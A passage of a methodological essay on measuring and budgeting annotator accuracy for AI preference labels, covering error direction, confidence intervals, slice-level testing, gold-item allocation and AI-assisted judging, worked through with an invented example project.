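Because both teams answered the same items, the developer should compare them item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the differences on each item, because items that are hard for both teams cancel out. On medical advice, Team B leads by eight points. If the developer treated the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval for that lead would run from −2 to 18 points. But if both teams missed the same ten items, and Team A missed another ten and Team B another two, the item-by-item comparison narrows the interval to between 1 and 15 points,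 which is fairly good evidence that Team B is better.

### The direction of mistakes

The accuracy figure counts two opposite mistakes equally. On a question about cleaning products, an annotator might prefer a response that explains how to produce toxic gas, which trains the assistant to help someone cause harm. Or she might prefer one that refuses to tell a worried parent which products to keep apart, which trains it to withhold a warning that prevents accidents.

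The report therefore divides the mistakes by direction. Suppose that the worse response is harmful in 60 of the 100 dual-use items and over-cautious in the other 40:

| Mistake | Team A | Team B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred the harmful response | 35 of 60 (58%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Preferred the over-cautious response | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| All mistakes | 45 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The teams are equally over-cautious and differ only on harmful responses. Each rate needs its own denominator. An annotator who always chose the more cautious response would score 60%, more than Team A, but would get all 40 over-cautious items wrong. The project sets a separate limit for each direction, with a stricter one for harmful responses.

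Two annotators can agree on most items even when one flags many more as harmful than the other. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people checked the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. With those totals, they could have agreed on as many as 94.5% of the pairs, even though the second person flagged over a third fewer.

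Automated judges can also err mostly in one direction. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers rechecked a judge's safety verdicts. They overturned 27 of 228 "unsafe" verdicts (12%) but only 4 of 228 "safe" ones (2%), so the judge was stricter than they were. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests responses to dual-use prompts, reports both the size and direction of its automatic grader's errors. The grader tended to rate responses as less helpful than people did.

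Some slices need more than two error categories. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) sorts HealthBench conversations into emergencies, non-emergencies and cases where urgency depends on a missing fact. It reports separately how often models send non-emergencies to emergency care and how often they do so when they should first consider the missing fact. The project could use the same categories for medical advice, because sending people to hospital unnecessarily is a different mistake from failing to ask about chest pain.

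Specialists do not always prefer the safer response. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose between two AI answers and to score each for harmlessness. In 4.0% of 5,162 comparisons, clinicians preferred the answer they had scored as less safe. In 46.0%, they scored the preferred answer no higher than the other, but this figure includes ties, so the 4.0% is better evidence of a conflict between preference and safety. That conflict supports asking about safety separately wherever the guideline ranks safety above other qualities.

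### Small samples and perfect scores

The obvious objection to slice reports is that rare slices have too few items for a reliable result. It is a fair objection, and a perfect score makes the problem easy to miss. If a team's true error rate is p, it will answer n independent items without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

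p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a team labels 100 gold items without a mistake, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3%, so it could still mislabel 15 of 500 self-harm comparisons. With only ten gold items, the limit is 26%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 items, all labeled correctly.

Elhassan and colleagues found dangerous errors in 89.9% of AI responses about heart traces, 3.6% of the 2,084 responses about reproductive health and none of the 41 about general surgery. Even if those 41 were a simple random sample, the true rate for surgery could be as high as 7%, so the study gives little reason to think that the models are safer on surgery than on reproductive health.

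Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval is slightly too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, with a separate interval for each part of a benchmark, however large the whole benchmark is. Miller recommends the usual formula, which works well for a test with thousands of questions. For a slice of 100, Bowyer and colleagues' advice is safer and takes no extra effort.

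Wide intervals are still useful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, reports human agreement separately for 158 representative cases and 40 borderline ones. The 95% interval for kappa is 0.69 to 0.87 on the representative cases and 0.57 to 0.91 on the borderline ones. The estimate for borderline cases is much less certain, which a single interval for all 198 cases would have hidden.

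If a result is inconclusive, the developer can add items, or combine results from several months if the guideline and the annotators haven't changed. Team B scored 85% on self-harm, but it would have to maintain that score over about 250 items to show that its accuracy is above 80%. The whole project has only 500 self-harm comparisons, so specialists might as well check every label, which would both measure accuracy and correct the mistakes.

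### Repeated answers to the same items

Collecting more answers to each gold item only partly makes up for having too few items. Some items are easy for everyone and others mislead almost everyone, so a second answer to an item adds less information than the first answer to a new one. If four members of a team answer each of the 100 self-harm items, the resulting 400 answers are less informative than answers to 400 different items would be.

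The within-item correlation, ρ, measures how strongly answers to the same item tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone always gives the same answer. With m answers to each item and N answers in all, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision is:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If answers to the same item have a correlation of 0.3, 400 answers over 100 items are equivalent to about 211 independent answers (400 / 1.9). If the 400 answers cover only 20 items, with 20 answers each, they are equivalent to about 60 (400 / 6.7). For a score of 60%, the margin of error is then about 12 points, compared with 5 points for 400 independent answers. More answers on the same 20 items would barely help, because at this correlation they can never be equivalent to more than 67 independent answers.

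Groups of related questions cause the same problem in tests of language models. The reading test DROP, for example, has several questions on each passage. On one Anthropic model's results, Miller found that the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was three times larger once he allowed for this grouping. He calculates the correction from the scores, so the developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals are still too narrow when there is little data, so they don't justify much confidence in the result for a slice of 20 items.

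The formula also ignores correlation within annotators. If one annotator misunderstands the self-harm rule, all her answers will be less reliable. Suppose ten annotators each give 40 of the 400 answers to the 100 items. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench labels to differences between physicians. If the correlation within the project's annotators were that low (0.024), the 400 answers would be worth about 141 independent ones instead of 211. The report should therefore give the numbers of items and annotators alongside the number of answers.

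### False alarms and overlapping slices

The more slices a developer checks, the more likely one is to look bad by chance. If each test wrongly flags an adequate slice 5% of the time, a report with 20 independent slices will contain at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

In HealthBench, disagreement was highest in vascular surgery, at 31.8%, compared with 20.8% in family medicine, but vascular surgery had only 44 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 300 pairs of specialties and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, they could have expected about 15 false findings even if all the specialties had the same disagreement rate.

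In Holm's method, a common correction, the developer calculates for each slice how likely a result at least this bad would be if the slice met its standard. With 20 slices, the slice with the smallest probability counts as a failure only if that probability is below 5%/20, or 0.25%. The next smallest has to be below 5%/19, and so on, until one is not below its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction or a less strict one to every comparison it runs, including those the user might have preferred to leave out.

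The correction has a serious drawback for safety because it can miss real failures. A team that scores 71 out of 100 on self-harm may well be failing, since a team at the 80% standard would score that low only about 2% of the time, but Holm's method would not flag it in a report on 20 slices. The project instead retests the slice on new items after every uncorrected alarm, as it does for individual annotators. An adequate slice would have to fail twice by chance, which happens 0.25% of the time. Over 20 slices, the chance of at least one double false alarm is about 5%, the same protection that Holm's method gives, and the developer still looks into every alarm.

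Overlapping categories need a different remedy. For sampling, the project counts an overdose question as self-harm only, so the medical row leaves it out. A developer who wants to know about all medical questions can add these items back, provided they keep their sampling weights. In the trial, each medical item represents 15 comparisons and each self-harm item represents 5. Suppose 30 of the self-harm items also involve medicine, and Team A got 12 of them right. Its accuracy on all medical questions is:

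(80 × 15 + 12 × 5) / (100 × 15 + 30 × 5) = 76%

Without the weights, the figure would be 71%. The overdose questions can appear in both topic rows, but the developer must count them only once in the overall figure. They should also have their own row, because a team that fails on overdoses can score badly on two topics for that reason alone.

### When a slice fails

Once Team A fails on the self-harm slice, the developer keeps the team's self-harm labels out of training and looks for the cause. If a few annotators made most of the mistakes, they may need retraining. If Team A's annotators all miss the same items and Team B's don't, the teams probably learned to interpret the rule differently.

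Retraining suits annotators who have the knowledge but misapply a rule. Team A's dual-use annotators may be rewarding detailed answers without considering what the details could be used for. After a refresher session, they take a new test. Their scores are likely to improve somewhat even without training, because the low score was probably partly bad luck, so a small improvement is not enough to return them to that work.

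Rerouting requests is faster. If Team A labels the everyday requests and Team B labels the high-risk ones, expected overall accuracy rises to 91.7%, higher than either team's alone, and the number of wrong high-risk labels falls from 725 to 335. Matching annotators to narrow specialties may add less. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when they judged cases in their own field, although they had to infer each physician's specialty, so they could have missed a real effect.

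Rerouting doesn't fix labels the developer has already collected. If Team A had labeled the 500 self-harm comparisons, about 200 labels would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The project would have all 500 relabeled, since they are only 1% of the work. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) suggests that relabeling helps modestly. The study used new human labels for borderline prompts that a safety classifier had got wrong. Training on these instead of the original labels raised the average F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms, from 0.800 to 0.811. The new annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.55, so relabeled boundary cases still need adjudication.

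If careful annotators on both teams make the same mistake, the developer should rewrite the guideline or add the missing context. In HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. These gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement will remain after they are filled. After any rule change, once items have been rechecked and relabeled, annotators must pass a test on unseen gold items before the slice returns to normal work.

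## Dividing the budget between gold items and ordinary labels

Gold items cost money that could have bought ordinary labels. In the invented project, whose prices are also invented, an annotator earns $2 per comparison, so the 50,000 ordinary labels cost $100,000. An expert label costs $10. The developer budgets for three of these per gold item, two from the first reviewers and one for later blind checks, and 30% of items also need $15 of adjudication:

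3 × $10 + 30% × $15 = $34.50

The 600 gold items therefore cost $20,700. Paying the forty annotators for their 2,400 answers to these items adds $4,800, for a total of $25,500. The same money would buy 12,750 more comparisons, about a quarter more data. The total excludes smaller expenses, such as paid screening tests and the $3,000 for decoys.

### Allocating 600 items

The best way to divide the 600 items among the slices depends on what the developer wants to know. For the most precise estimate of Team A's overall accuracy, items should go where most of the work is and where the answers vary most. If a slice has a share W of the work and an accuracy of p, its best allocation is:

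n = 600 × W√(p(1 − p)) / (the sum of W√(p(1 − p)) over all slices)

With Team A's accuracies (92% on everyday requests, 80% on medical advice, 60% on self-harm and 55% on dual-use), the formula assigns 553 items to everyday requests and only 47 to the three high-risk slices together. If the developer instead wants the same margin of error in every slice, the share of the work drops out and each slice gets items in proportion to p(1 − p). The table compares both allocations with the project's own, as if all 600 items were random draws:

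| | Best overall average | Equal precision in every slice | The project's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday items | 553 | 61 | 300 |
| Medical items | 26 | 133 | 100 |
| Self-harm items | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| Dual-use items | 11 | 206 | 100 |
| Margin of error, overall | 2.2 points | 6.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Margin of error, self-harm | about 30 points | 6.8 points | 9.6 points |

The first allocation is nearly useless for deciding whether Team A can label self-harm comparisons. The project's allocation widens the overall margin of error by 0.7 points but cuts the self-harm margin by two-thirds, which is a good tradeoff for a developer who cares about harm.

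Halving the margin in every slice to 3.4 points would take four times as many gold items, or 2,400, and cost $82,800. About 800 of them would have to be about self-harm, but the project has only 500 such comparisons.

### How wrong labels affect a trained model

Whether gold items are worth their cost also depends on how much damage wrong labels do. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured that damage on summaries and dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained a smaller language model on them. They counted how often the reward model preferred the trained model's response over the original model's.

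When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm when half were. The models were small by current standards, and the same reward model determined which labels were correct and judged the results.

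Models also tolerated a good deal of random error in later experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a score on the RewardBench benchmark of 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were arbitrary and 0.757 when half were, with larger losses on reasoning and difficult chat. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), reward models of different sizes followed much the same trend after simulated noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although the researchers suspect that noisy data require more comparisons before the trend is clear.

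A developer may not notice the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the winner and loser in up to half the pairs of a public preference dataset and trained two small reward models. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between better and worse responses halved once 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for the other. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of responses to choose from grew. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, so even a model trained on the unswapped labels was an imperfect standard.

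The two experiments seem to conflict about which errors matter most. Gao and colleagues found little difference between spreading errors evenly and concentrating them on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' simulated annotators at worst chose at random on a close pair, so some of their errors canceled out, whereas Wu reversed every close pair, so no errors canceled out. When annotators all misread the same clause, their errors are more like Wu's. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real errors also cluster, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

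Team A's error rates of 40% on self-harm and 45% on dual-use requests are in the range where Gao and colleagues found the steepest losses, although its overall rate of 9% looks harmless by these standards. They varied the error rate across whole datasets, so the same curve may not hold within a slice. Simple arithmetic still suggests that better labels would help on self-harm. Of Team A's 500 self-harm labels, 300 would be right and 200 wrong, a surplus of 100 correct labels. Spending $25,500 on more comparisons of the same quality would increase that surplus to about 126, while raising accuracy to 90% on the existing 500 would increase it to 400.

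For everyday requests, by contrast, more data would raise the surplus from 39,900 to about 50,100, while improving accuracy from 92% to 96% would raise it only to 43,700. The surplus is a crude measure because it ignores shared mistakes and the value of variety, but it supports spending on more data for everyday requests and on better quality for the high-risk slices.

### Other uses of the money

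At Team A's accuracies, 725 of the 2,500 high-risk labels would be wrong. The next table estimates how many of these errors each purchase would prevent. It assumes that experts are right 90% of the time, that ordinary annotators make independent mistakes, and that a $2,000 rewrite of the dual-use rules would raise accuracy on that slice from 55% to 75%:

| Purchase | Cost | Wrong high-risk labels prevented | Cost per error prevented |
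|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearer dual-use rules | $2,000 | 100 | $20 |
| Expert labels on self-harm and dual-use | $10,000 | 325 | $31 |
| Expert labels on all three high-risk slices | $25,000 | 475 | $53 |
| Two more ordinary labels on each high-risk comparison | $10,000 | 180 | $55 |
| 12,750 more ordinary comparisons | $25,500 | 0 | |

The rewrite is the cheapest option and would keep working on later batches, but its effect is the least certain. If annotators already understand the rule but lack the knowledge to apply it, the rewrite will prevent almost no errors. Expert labels are good value for self-harm and dual-use requests but poor value for medical advice, where Team A is already right 80% of the time and preventing each error would cost $100. The last purchase would add about 185 wrong high-risk labels.

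Additional ordinary labels cost less if the developer buys them only where they could change the verdict. Abraham and colleagues argue against collecting the same number of answers to every question. One or two people are enough to confirm that facebook.com is a good result for a search for "facebook", but judging an obscure site about solar storms takes more people. On the platform they studied, difficulty was spread almost evenly over a wide range, so no fixed number suited most questions. In the project, the developer could buy a second label for each high-risk comparison and a third only if the first two differ. This would give the same majority verdicts as three labels each, for about $6,900 instead of $10,000, though the verdicts would still be wrong wherever most annotators share a mistake.

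The developer needs the gold set to know which of these purchases to make, but the gold set prevents no errors by itself. The trial of Teams A and B needed 400 gold items and 800 answers, which would cost $15,400 at these prices. The trial would prevent 390 wrong labels, at about $39 each, if its result led the developer to give the high-risk work to Team B, but it would prevent none if the developer would have done so anyway.

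### Human checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on what human checking adds. The researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them to train a family of reward models. People checked a small portion, called gold, and language models labeled a larger portion, called silver. "Gold" has a weaker meaning here than in the project. A person must have verified the label, often with a search engine or an AI assistant, but several reviewers or adjudication are not required.

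The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each gold pair the model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times, then filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically.

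They also removed parts of the process to see which ones mattered. In tests on a single cycle, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. When the language models were given human-checked examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with their unaided labels. Over all eight cycles, the full process reached 83.0, while a version without human guidance reached about 74.5. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial data produced almost no improvement.

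Another test separated the value of human time from the value of what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of the task and guidance for that item | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

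The three sets of annotations covered different pairs, and models trained on them already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. The 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels may therefore not be real. The larger gain from the full protocol is more convincing, and is a good reason to spend on guidelines and reference tools before paying for more opinions.

These results apply to training data and were obtained with language models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models working without human help might do better. In a later test, the researchers' language models voting together averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained only on the 26 million curated pairs. This makes it less likely that filtering by language models alone will always fail.

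Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of a checked pair at $0.10 to $0.70, compared with the project's $34.50. Both prices can be reasonable, because a single mistake among hundreds of thousands of training pairs does little damage, while a mistake in a gold item that tests forty annotators can cause some of them to lose work. Their sample budget of $50,000 puts half toward 50,000 human-checked pairs and the rest toward silver labels and automatic filtering, but the 500,000 silver labels it suggests would use up the second half, leaving nothing for the filtering.

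The project can adopt the retrieval step without retraining anything. It already searches for comparisons that a new rule affects, and it can search the same way for comparisons that resemble the gold items annotators miss. Specialists would relabel those first.

### AI help with the gold set

AI tools can save experts' time on work that produces evidence a person can check. They can find the leaflet for a cold remedy, run the code in a response, check a response against a word limit or flag two gold items whose rationales conflict. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had language models check factual responses in batches before annotators read each response and made the final judgment.

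Letting an AI model supply the gold label is riskier. If the model wrongly accepts the confident answer about the flu powder and a hurried reviewer approves its choice, the mistake becomes the standard. A careful pharmacist will then fail the item, while annotators who copy from a similar chatbot will pass. Agreement with the gold labels can be high despite this problem. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues had their gold pairs relabeled, people without AI tools matched 81% of the labels on objective questions, while language models guided by human-checked examples matched 93%. But people using AI tools had produced many of those gold labels, so the models may have matched some of them by making the same mistakes.

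Reviewers can also fail to notice that a displayed answer is wrong. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and explain their choice. On some trials, the page asking for the explanation showed the rejected response as if they had picked it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the substituted response. The experiment did not test AI suggestions, but its result is another reason for reviewers to work blind.

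Replacing one of the three expert labels with an AI label on all 600 items would save about $6,000, less than 5% of the project's total spending. The project does this only on the 300 everyday items, saving about $3,000, and uses only human experts for the rest. It still checks a random sample of items where the labels agree, and even a small check can catch a large fault. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, so checking a few dozen would probably have exposed it.

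### Combining a few expert labels with many AI labels

AI judgments are safer when the developer uses gold items to measure and correct their errors. Prediction-powered inference does this for averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in a form equivalent to:

estimate = human average on the gold items + λ × (AI average on the other items − AI average on the gold items)

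The weight λ controls how much the AI judgments count, and setting it to 0 ignores them. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the AI judge is biased, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

Suppose an AI judge checks 10,000 of the project's everyday labels, at 2 cents each, and accepts 88% of them. On 300 everyday gold items, it accepts 87% of the annotators' answers, but 91% are right. The judge is too strict by four points, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 91% + (88% − 87%) = 92%. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of all answers and wrongly accepts 1%, the margin of error falls from 3.2 points with gold items alone to 2.8. With the best weight, λ ≈ 0.59, it falls to 2.3. Without the judge, the developer would need nearly 590 gold items for that precision, so $200 of AI checks would replace about $10,000 of expert work.

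The judge in this example is unusually good. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's preferences matched people's in 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict where the model and people would agree, and used its predictions to filter the AI labels.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out when a cheap judge is worth using and how many of the items it sees should also go to the expensive one. If V is the variance of the expensive ratings, E is the average squared difference between the two judges, and the prices are c for the cheap judge and C for the expensive one, the best share is:

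share = √[(c / C) × E / (V − E)]

For right-or-wrong verdicts, E is the rate of disagreement. In the everyday example, V is 0.082 and E is 0.06, so the developer should send about 4% of the items to experts. The formula applies only if E is below V × C / (C + c). Otherwise, the developer should pay for expert ratings on every item. Team A's self-harm answers have a variance of 0.24, so a judge that disagreed with experts on a quarter of them would fail this test. GPT-5.2 would also fail with its 31.66% disagreement on a plain choice between A and B, where the variance can't exceed 0.25. Such a judge could still provide a little information if it were given a lower weight.

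Angelopoulos and colleagues also tried sending more items to the expensive judge when the cheap one was uncertain. On comparisons of two chatbots, this achieved the same precision with about 40% of the usual budget. But the expensive judge in that test was a vote among answers from a Gemini model, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

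Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. They found smaller savings in practice. The same reasoning suggests that an AI judge will help least on the slices where it knows no more than the annotators.

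The project should calculate the correction separately for each slice, because a judge that is too strict about recipes may be too lenient about overdoses. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes one version that sets the weight slice by slice and another for small samples. All these methods need randomly drawn gold items with correct labels. Because the methods estimate an average, they can't show which of the 50,000 labels are wrong or settle an annotator's appeal.

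### When to stop buying gold items

Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that developers stop paying for more training data when another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a set amount, such as 0.3 points. For gold items, a better rule is to buy another only if it could change a decision.

Team A has already failed on self-harm, with 60 right out of 100. Even if it got the next 50 items right, the top of its 95% interval would still be just below the required 80%, so testing it on more items would be a waste. Team B got 85 out of 100, which is too close to 80% to decide. Settling it would take about 150 more items and cost $5,175. Expert labels for all 500 self-harm comparisons would cost $5,000, so they are the better purchase.

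The one-point difference between the teams on everyday requests could affect which team gets that work, but it is too small to be worth measuring. If the teams' mistakes were unrelated, confirming the difference would take about 6,000 gold items and cost more than $200,000, twice the price of the labels.

A single gold item rarely changes the developer's decision, so the developer should consider a batch at a time. Fifty more dual-use items cost $1,725. If there is a 10% chance that they will lead the developer to relabel the slice, and relabeling would prevent 80 wrong labels, the batch prevents eight wrong labels on average. The developer should buy it if preventing one wrong dual-use label is worth more than about $216. Both the chance and the value are guesses, but writing them down shows what the decision depends on.

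The developer should set the batch sizes in advance too. If it checks the score after every batch and stops at the first pass, a team that falls short gets several chances to pass by luck. A new guideline, a new model or a new group of annotators can reopen a settled decision, so the project reserves some money for future gold items.
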